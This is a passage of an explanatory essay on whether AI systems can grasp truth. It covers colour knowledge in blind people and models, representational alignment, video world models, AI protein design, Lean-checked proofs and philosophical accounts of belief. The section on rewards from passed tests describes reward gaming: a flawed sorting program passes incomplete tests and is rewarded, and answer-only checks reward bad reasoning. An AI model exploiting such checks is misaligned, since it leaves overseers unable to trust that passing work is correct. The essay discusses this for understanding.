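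A later study found that blind participants reasoned well about color even when they lacked some facts about it. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, Barratt (2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said bananas are usually yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and two books to be different colors. They also reasoned similarly about objects from an imaginary island, which neither group could have seen or read about.

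People can also know a fact without relying on it much to group things. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color to sort them.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects included fairy tale books, which are deliberately colorful, and instruction manuals, which usually aren't colorful. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's answers. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

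Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colors to objects whose colors serve a purpose, but they may have reached their answers in different ways. One blind participant explained that colors in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", as a sighted person's would. The model could have relied on a huge store of descriptions, since it also correctly gives pink as the color of axolotls, and Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasons from purpose. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was nearly five standard deviations above its average, while both groups of people gave ordinary figures.

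This result may not show what a model can learn from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. If Xu and colleagues are right, some of GPT-4's knowledge of color may have come from pictures.

Activations give a more direct view of what a model has learned about color. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a match between language models and human color perception. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that this match is strongest in the early to middle layers and fades towards the output. The paper attributes this to the later layers serving next-word prediction, which doesn't require similar colors to stay close together. The match is also better for descriptions that contain a basic color word than for indirect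 or figurative ones. Text evidently teaches models a good deal about how colors relate, but mostly through their standard names.

### Photographs and captions

If text carries this much visual information, models trained on text and models trained on images might arrange things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it with a diagram in which images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave. As models of either kind improve, they should recover more of that reality and so become more alike.

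Testing this requires a way to compare networks whose activations have nothing in common, not even the number of dimensions. Huh and colleagues compared neighbors. They took photographs with captions, ran the photographs through an image model and ran the captions through a language model. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items whose photographs have the most similar activations, and B(i) the k items whose captions do. With n items, the alignment score is

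(1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common. Suppose there are five items, k is 2, and the image model is strongly influenced by the color yellow.

| Item | Neighbors by photograph | Neighbors by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | Taxi, banana | Taxi, tram | 1/2 |
| Taxi | School bus, banana | School bus, tram | 1/2 |
| Tram | School bus, taxi | School bus, taxi | 2/2 |
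| Banana | School bus, taxi | Apple, school bus | 1/2 |
| Apple | Banana, taxi | Banana, school bus | 1/2 |

The score is 0.6, only slightly above the average of k/(n − 1), or 0.5, for neighbors chosen at random. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors, for which chance is about 0.01. Their scores rose with the strength of the language model but reached only about 0.16. This is far above chance, but most neighbors still differed even between the most similar models.

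In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that alignment collapsed as they added more items, unless k grew in proportion. For example, if someone adds a thousand photographs of school buses, each bus's two nearest neighbors will be other buses. In the image model, these may be buses seen from the same angle, while in the language model they may be buses with similarly worded captions. Both models still group buses together, but the nearest neighbors no longer match. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share only coarse structure. They also found that alignment stopped rising with model strength among recent models.

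Some of the agreement could be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the evidence for convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets that work as showing that apparent alignment may partly reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations. One way to check is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match their photographs, because any similarity that remains can't come from the things in the pictures.

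*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises the disjunction problem. The question about the frog and the flies is one example. Neither measuring what a state correlates with nor finding a similar state in a second model can show whether the state represents flies or just small dark moving things. The paper suggests that strengthening the hypothesis would require examining how models use their states in tasks.

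The coarse agreement also has more than one explanation. Buses and taxis really are alike, but people choose what to photograph and write about, and they usually write captions while looking at the pictures. Two models could resemble each other because both learned from human interests. The shared information is still useful in practice. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models learned to solve visual tasks from language alone, with captions in place of images.

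Even if the two models agreed completely about which things are alike, that wouldn't establish which statements are true. Both might represent school buses as similar to taxis, but that doesn't tell us whether a bus is at the stop now. A live camera image could show whether one is there, if the model used it.

### Yann LeCun's four-year-old

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that text is too thin a source for human-level intelligence. In 2024 he compared a language model's training text with what reaches a child's eyes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

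16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He put the text used to train the largest models at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much. He also argues that the data differs in content. Small children learn that a cup pushed off a table will fall and that a toy behind a cushion still exists, but few people write such things down.

LeCun's comparison of bytes is the weaker half of his case. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in many bytes and learns almost nothing, whereas the sentence "Jupiter takes about 12 years to go round the sun" summarizes years of observation. Children blind from birth receive hardly any of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they grow up able to reason about the world, and even about color. LeCun can fairly reply that blind children touch, hear and move around, but that shifts the argument from the quantity of visual data to the value of having a body.

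LeCun doesn't propose predicting every pixel of a video, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. He proposes training a system to predict an encoding of what comes next, which can leave such details out. If x is the present frame, a is an action and y is the next frame, training lowers

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

where E turns a frame into a list of numbers and P predicts the next list. A system could reduce this to zero by giving every frame the same encoding, so designers have to add safeguards against that. The formula compares two internal states, and in that respect it resembles a test of coherence. But y comes from a camera. If the cup falls and the system has predicted that it will stay, the prediction is off because of what happened to the cup, whatever anyone has written about it.

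Meta built V-JEPA 2 on this principle and released it in June 2025. The system learned from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To have it move an object, researchers gave it a picture of the goal. It predicted the results of many possible actions and chose those whose predicted results were closest to the picture. Meta reported that the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. Since it had so little robot data, it had evidently learned much of what it needed from the video.

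Text and still images also help robots handle objects. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which was trained on images and text from the web as well as robot recordings. Xu and colleagues mention it as a step towards embodied models. In situations its robot data had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. This improvement counts against a strong reading of LeCun's argument, but a weaker reading is still tenable because neither system could have controlled an arm without data from robots.

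Acting also lets a system separate causes from things that merely occur together. Umbrellas and wet streets appear together in recorded video, and a system that only watches may never learn whether umbrellas make streets wet. A robot could open an umbrella on a dry day and check whether the street gets wet. GPT-6-Astra did something similar in a simulated room when it chose a collision that would distinguish two explanations for the balls' changing colors. But a robot learns from acting on the world only if the result changes something inside it. If its arm misses a cup and repeats the same movement, the robot hasn't learned from the miss.

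### What 322 proteins can teach a model

Laboratory tests give a language model contact with the world even if it has no body, because people or machines can carry out its proposals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins using reasoning and code. In the first experiment, the task was to design small proteins that would each attach to one of five target proteins. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model proposed ways a designed protein might interact with the receptor, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow those interactions.

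According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Specialized models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the units of a protein) and chose which designs to test.

| Laboratory test | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
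| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

At least one new protein bound to each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a success rate of 19 percent, though in a separate experiment. The higher rates in the last two rows come from an easier task, in which the researchers started with antibodies that already bound.

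Laboratory tests supplied a check that computed scores can't, because whether a protein binds in a test tube doesn't depend on what a program predicts. On MotifBench, a benchmark that asks for proteins built around a specified structural feature, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Programs judge those designs, so a mistake built into the programs would go unnoticed.

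If the researchers keep the 35 proteins that bound and discard the other 287, every protein in their collection has passed the test, but the model's weights have not changed. If the model generated another 322 designs under the same conditions, we would expect about 35 to bind. The laboratory has filtered the model's output, and the information about which designs failed is in the researchers' records.

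They could instead put the results in the model's prompt. Its activations would then reflect the failures, and its next designs might improve, but only while the results remained in the prompt. To make a lasting change, they would have to train the model on the results. The reward would depend on whether the protein bound, not on what raters believed, so on the teleosemantic account the internal states that survived training would plausibly be about proteins.

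A failure is harder to learn from than a success, however, because several things could have caused it. Suppose that 40 percent of the model's shapes are suitable and that the specialized program finds a working sequence for 27 percent of those. Then 0.40 × 0.27, or 10.8 percent, of the designs will bind, close to the rate in the experiment. Before the test, the probability that a given shape is unsuitable is 0.60. After a failure it is

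0.60 / (1 − 0.108) ≈ 0.67

which is hardly any change. If only suitable shapes can bind, a success raises the probability that the shape is suitable from 0.40 to 1. A model trained to treat every failure as a bad shape would give up many good ones. To find out which part went wrong, researchers would have to try several sequences for the same shape.

Even a higher success rate after training wouldn't show that the model represented proteins better, because it might only have memorized which designs work on those targets. Researchers could check by training it on results for four of the five targets and counting how many of its new designs bind to the fifth.

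## Is truth in mathematics and code a different case?

In mathematics, and to a large extent in code, a system's computational space may contain everything that truth requires, as SHRDLU's database did for its blocks. Whether 91 is prime depends only on arithmetic, so a short program can settle it by finding that 7 × 13 = 91. A designed protein, by contrast, has to be tested outside the computer because its binding depends on chemistry.

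### What Lean certifies

Most of the AI-written proofs that drew attention in late 2026 came with a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author writes a statement using precise definitions, then writes a proof. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already accepted, and the axioms. One of Lean's three standard axioms lets a mathematician pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

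Lean's reference manual warns that an accepted proof doesn't show that the statement is the one its author intended. It also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with proofs from people who may be trying to cheat. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator checks that the AI system proved exactly that statement from the permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several kernels by different programmers, so that a bug in one is unlikely to let an invalid proof through.

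### Three plus three makes twenty

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. Suppose an author expresses "p + q equals n" by requiring the difference to be zero:

for every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0

In ordinary arithmetic, this is Goldbach's conjecture for numbers from 6 upwards. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every n, and the proof is trivial. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a statement with a flaw of this kind, and all six kernels accepted its proof. The kernels worked correctly, because the formal statement is a theorem, although it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

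A flaw can also make a statement too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will ever pass. Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) reproduces the statement that Anthropic's models proved, which requires all three numbers to be greater than zero. An author trying to prove a theorem will probably notice a statement that is too strong, because no proof will work, while a statement that is too weak makes the work suspiciously easy. In a disproof, the danger is a statement that is too strong, because someone could refute the faulty version of Fermat in one line and announce that Fermat was wrong.

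A person who knows Lean can spot either mistake in a short statement, but longer statements are harder to check. According to the Xena blog, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions were right. This is reasonable, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

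Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the result in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves a corollary.

The written proof can also differ from the one that was checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying text. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is still proved when the two proofs differ, but the check doesn't support the written one.

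### The proofs of November and December 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but a fast method can compute the determinant without writing them all out. Valiant conjectured that no method of comparable speed exists for the permanent.

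Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains how much the proofs establish. According to Anthropic's, computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least

exp( c · (log n)^(4/3) )

additions and multiplications, for some constant c greater than 0. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k · log n). For large n, (log n)^(4/3) is bigger than any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a slightly weaker result. Both come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a far stricter check than journals normally require. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that many specialists had seen this result as a step towards P versus NP, which is still open.

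Three days earlier, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth, but whose inverse, the cube root, is not because it has a vertical tangent at zero. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. Finding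 one map that isn't smooth in both directions doesn't disprove this, because a counterexample is a space with that topology for which no such map to the sphere exists.

The Lean proof establishes that at least one such exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue, for instance, that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar points out that the Lean theorem doesn't cover this claim.

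### What people still supplied

People chose these questions. Valiant had asked his 47 years before, and topologists had worked on exotic spheres for decades.

People also supplied many of the concepts. Morrison (2026) recounts in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI's lead paper uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The Lean proof takes a different route, and Morrison has started a project to formalize the lead paper's proof. Human experts have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library. But people's share of the work is shrinking. AI systems wrote the library that defines the finite simple groups, so people only have to check that its definitions mean what they should.

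People may also need to understand the proofs, depending on what they want from them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't say he knows such a result until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. His objection is about his own knowledge, so it gives no reason to think any of the theorems are false.

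### Reward from a passed test

Checks that a program can run are useful for training as well as for verifying finished work. The developer collects problems that have such a check, such as a sum with a known answer, a programming task with tests, or a Lean statement that needs a proof. The model makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In one common method, the training program then computes

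Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem, and makes attempt i more or less probable in proportion to Aᵢ. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs once the developer has chosen the check, unlike a rater's verdict on the height of the Eiffel Tower. On the teleosemantic account, internal states that survive this training could have the function of tracking whether a program works or a mathematical step follows.

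But a check, like a formal statement, can fail to capture what people intended. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A program that sorts the list and deletes repeats will pass every test, and training will reward it. Similarly, checking only the final answer to a math problem rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

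It is less clear how far the gains carry over to questions that no program can settle, such as whether a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

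The gap could widen even if some of the improvement carries over, because both kinds of performance could be improving at different speeds. The rejected papers don't isolate the effect of training either, since a long research project can fail for many reasons. A cleaner test would have experts compare one model's work on open-ended questions before and after training by automatic checks, without knowing which was which. Habits such as trying a second approach could well help with those questions, but the training gives no direct signal about whether a question is interesting.

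### A robot on a grid

Experiments on code can show whether a model that produces working programs also represents what they do. In Jin and Rinard (2023), *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, the programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, using five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the training text showed five grids before and after it ran, but never the states in between.

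By the end of training, 92.4 percent of the programs that the network wrote for new pairs of grids worked. As the network wrote each command, Jin and Rinard used probes to read from its activations the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the share of working programs as both rose.

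The activations might have contained only the starting grid and the commands so far, and the probe might have worked out the robot's position itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, reran the same programs, and trained new probes to read the new results from the old activations. If the activations held only the grid and the commands, a probe should have been able to learn either set of meanings equally well. The table shows where a robot that starts facing north ends up after "turn right, move, move", and the percentage accuracy of three kinds of probe.

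| Meaning of the commands | Where the robot ends up | Linear probe | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two squares east, facing east | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Left and right swapped | Two squares west, facing west | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| All five commands reassigned | One square north, facing south | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

Every probe was most accurate with the original meanings. Swapping left and right lowered accuracy only slightly, which makes sense because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one, so a probe can compute it from the true position. Reassigning every command destroys that relation, and accuracy fell further. But the most powerful probe reached 76.1 percent on meanings the network had never learned, so it was evidently computing much of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the robot's position in the activations,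 as researchers did with discs in Othello-GPT, so their result doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose commands.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends the approach to models that edit real software. It reports that linear probes could predict better than chance whether the code an agent was working on would compile and whether it passed its tests. The best probe for whether code was well formed had an AUROC of 0.78. Most of the probes also worked on a second collection of tasks without retraining. But an agent often sees error messages and test results as it works, so some of what the probes detect may come from the agent reading those results rather than working out what the code does.

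### When plus means minus

A programming language's rules determine what a program does, and someone can change those rules without changing the program's text. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs and a complete set of formal rules for running them. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, rare letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models correctly predicted the final values of a program's variables.

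| Model | Usual rules | Familiar symbols swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |

QwQ could evidently follow rules given in its prompt, because it did well with letters it had hardly ever seen. But it failed when a symbol already had a strong meaning from training. *Thinking Machines* (2025) offers an explanation that fits this failure. It holds that models reconstruct a program's state from patterns in ordinary code rather than simulating the program running, and that this breaks down when code departs from familiar forms.

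Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that this explanation doesn't apply to every model, at least for short programs. But on much longer, randomly generated programs, its accuracy was 69 percent with the usual rules and 39 percent with the swapped ones. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) argues that such demanding tasks make it hard to tell where models start to fail. It proposes a simpler task, predicting only whether a program will halt with an error and which rule it broke.

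### Objects or rules

Whether a model that proves theorems grasps mathematical truth depends partly on what mathematical truth is. Platonists hold that numbers and shapes are abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. On this view, "there are infinitely many primes" is true in the same way as "Paris is in France", because it describes things as they are. Formalists and others with similar views hold that a mathematical statement is true when it follows from the chosen axioms, and that there are no further objects for it to describe.

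Formalists and platonists disagree about statements that the axioms don't settle. The continuum hypothesis, for example, states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. Formalists hold that there is no fact about whether the hypothesis is true until someone adds an axiom that settles it. For a platonist, it is already either true or false, but a prover that could derive every consequence of the current axioms still couldn't determine which.

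If truth is what follows from rules, a model working with Lean has all that truth requires inside its computational space. But the model might contribute very little. A program that produced random proofs until Lean accepted one would also end up with a theorem, without tracking what follows from what. The test with swapped symbols matters because a model that grasped truth in the formalist's sense should also adjust when the rules change. QwQ's 98 percent accuracy depended heavily on the usual rules, although it had looked like an ability to work out what follows from rules.

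If mathematical truth is about abstract objects, Lean's theorems are true only if its axioms are true of those objects, and a proof checker can't verify that. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked in 1973 how people could know anything about objects that have no effects on them, such as numbers. A text-only model is in much the same position as a mathematician here. Its lack of contact with Paris is a serious reason to doubt that its states are about Paris, but its lack of contact with numbers doesn't distinguish it from people, because they have no contact with numbers either.

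Structure may also do more to determine what a representation refers to in mathematics than it does elsewhere. Unlike the squares of an Othello board, the whole numbers have no symmetry that would let two of them be swapped. Zero is the only one with nothing before it, 1 is the only one that comes just after zero, and so on, so a state with the right place in the order can correspond to only one number. This doesn't hold everywhere in mathematics. Swapping i and −i, the two square roots of −1, preserves all of the arithmetic of complex numbers, so structure alone can't determine which root "i" names, for a person or for a model.

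## Must a system answer to the world, beyond representing it?

A system could refer to Paris and represent its layout accurately without treating the city itself as the standard for whether claims about Paris are true. Some philosophers argue that nothing counts as true or false for a system until it treats the world as that standard, but they disagree about what this requires. Some say the system lacks a connection to the world, which engineers might add with a search tool or a camera. Others say it lacks concern for the truth or a share in human responsibilities, which no such tool would provide.

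### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made one such argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same ideas, he defined reckoning as the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and judgment as dispassionate, deliberate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He expected reckoning systems to change the world but saw nothing in the AI of the time that approached judgment. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thought the obstacle was how algorithms engage with the world, not a lack of computing power. Better scores on tests of knowledge or mathematics therefore don't refute his argument.

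Part of his argument concerns registration, his term for how a system divides the world into objects. Programmers of early AI systems did this in advance. Winograd decided that SHRDLU's world consisted of blocks, pyramids, a box and a table, so the program never had to work out where one object ended and another began. Objects in the real world have less clear boundaries. Someone counting the islands in a lake has to decide whether to include a rock that floods every spring, and whether two ledges joined by a sandbar are one island or two. A sailor and a bird surveyor might have good reasons to count differently. Similarly, "Paris" has about 2 million inhabitants or more than 10 million, depending on whether the speaker includes the suburbs.

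Smith thought neural networks had an advantage here because they don't start from a fixed list of objects. But a language model learns from text in which people have already divided the world into categories, so it learns those categories along with the facts.

Smith held that truth requires a system to defer to the world over its own representation of it, because any way of dividing up the world can fit badly. If a surveyor's map of a lake shows 12 islands and she runs aground on a thirteenth, she corrects the map. To do that, she has to distinguish the map from the lake and defer to the lake when the two differ. A program that stores only the map can't make that distinction.

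Contact with the lake doesn't force this attitude on the surveyor, because she is usually nowhere near it. The blog post *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (drossbucket, 2022) mentions Smith's earlier idea that representation happens in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and total irrelevance. A thermostat is in constant contact with the temperature of its room, while the surveyor at her desk has no contact with the lake, though her map can still be wrong about it. On Smith's view, her commitment to getting the lake right keeps the map answerable to it while she is away.

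### A world with something at stake

Smith drew on two earlier critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people are already in a situation where some things matter, rather than starting with neutral facts and then working out which ones matter. To a carpenter, a hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for a roof, and the roof will keep a family dry. Dreyfus took this idea from Martin Heidegger, for whom a world is a setting of this kind, as in "the world of the theater". Such a setting has a history, and the people in it have something to gain or lose.

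Haugeland's *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) discusses the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Readers know that "it" refers to the raincoat because they know why someone would put a wet coat in a bathtub. He concluded that the trouble with AI was that computers "don't give a damn". Current models easily interpret sentences like this, so the example no longer shows that a system must care in order to understand them.

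In later work, Haugeland connected caring more closely with truth. A serious chess player who saw two white kings on the board would look again and ask who had been moving the pieces, rather than just noting the anomaly. If the pieces kept behaving impossibly, she would have to stop treating the situation as a game of chess. Haugeland called this refusal to let an impossibility pass "existential commitment", and Smith made it a requirement for judgment. This demands more than error correction, because the outcome has to matter to the player.

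### Evidence, indifference and standing

Murray Shanahan made a narrower argument in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022). When asked who first walked on the moon, a bare model computes which words would probably come next in human text. It cannot check those words against an outside reality, so Shanahan thought it misleading to say it believes the answer in the full sense. He applied this only to the bare model. A larger system that consults other sources or has a camera comes closer to having beliefs.

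Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue from the way people use language. When someone asserts that it is raining, the hearer can look out of the window to check. When someone says that John must be at home, "must" shows that the speaker is inferring it, perhaps from a light in his window. Giannakidou and Mari argue that both sentences rest on a judgment of truth, which needs both evidence from the world and the speaker's own perspective, including her preferences and private beliefs. They hold that ChatGPT has neither, so it can only mimic the judgment. They conclude that it can't form beliefs, even false ones, and can't choose to lie.

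The first half of that argument is dated, because a chatbot can now receive images of the weather from a camera or retrieve a weather report with a search tool. The second half is harder to assess because it partly rests on a definition. Giannakidou and Mari start from Aristotle's view that only living beings with language can form judgments, and they hold that an inanimate machine lacks this ability by definition. Anyone who rejects Aristotle's view needs another reason to accept their conclusion.

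In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to chatbots. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in at least a mild form, because the system aims to produce plausible text without regard for its truth.

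Calling a model "indifferent" to truth could mean that truth makes no difference to its output. Experiments on truth directions are evidence against that claim, since steering along such a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true or false. Some post-training also rewards accuracy. "Indifferent" could also mean that the model doesn't mind being wrong. Those results don't address this second claim, because a system's output can depend on a fact without the system caring about it, as a barometer's reading depends on air pressure.

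Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that AI systems don't take part in the social practice to which meaning belongs. In that practice, which Fenoglio draws from the philosopher Robert Brandom, people make commitments, challenge one another and keep track of who is entitled to claim what. A chatbot's output can be wrong, but the error doesn't count as the chatbot's own mistake because it has made no commitment. The people who used or deployed it bear the consequences. On this view, a world model is "a representation without a practice", and making it more detailed gives people a better artifact to interpret without bringing the system any closer to meaning.

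The argument extends to systems like those Yann LeCun proposes, which predict an encoding of the next video frame and leave out irrelevant detail. Fenoglio objects that the designers decide what is relevant when they write the system's objectives, and that nothing inside the system can contest their choice.

Fenoglio's account fits promises and expert testimony better than it fits maps. Suppose a castaway draws a map of the island's springs. If she puts a spring in the wrong valley, the map is wrong even if nobody challenges it, and she will go thirsty. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned to draw and read maps from other people. That may explain how her marks came to stand for springs, but whether the map is right still depends on where the water is.

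### Beliefs, libraries and birthdays

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make the case that language models have belief-like states. They argue that the models meet conditions that theories of representation impose, such as having internal states that carry information, affect behavior and match the structure of what they represent. But nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have these.

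The answer partly depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role in a system. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. Coding agents fit the interpretationist description quite well. An agent that breaks a job into parts, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail behaves as if it had beliefs about the code. But users set its goals, and by default it starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt can change how a model behaves.

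They suggest two explanations for the instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The chakras conversation is some evidence against applying the second explanation to every case, since the truth probe's output mostly changed along with Gemma's answers.

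They also answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do something only if they can. A finished model's weights no longer change, so it may seem to have no beliefs. They reply that a model can adjust within a conversation, as when it picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so it could have temporary beliefs even if what its weights store doesn't count as belief.

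Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library passes on what writers believed but has no beliefs of its own. They defend the library comparison for most new text, because a model could inherit its meaning from human writing, but see a problem when a model introduces a new name for a new thing. Suppose a coding agent finds a fault that nobody has noticed and calls it "the leap-day bug". No earlier human use of that name fixed what it refers to. The case would be easy to explain if the agent had beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist may accept that it does. Lederman and Mahowald add that beliefs in this sense don't require consciousness and that very simple creatures could have them.

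Another reply is that people also take most of what they know from others. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn their birthdays from relatives and certificates. Few have counted human chromosomes or measured the distance to the moon, and most will never correct an error about either. If truth required personal contact with every fact, people would have very few true beliefs.

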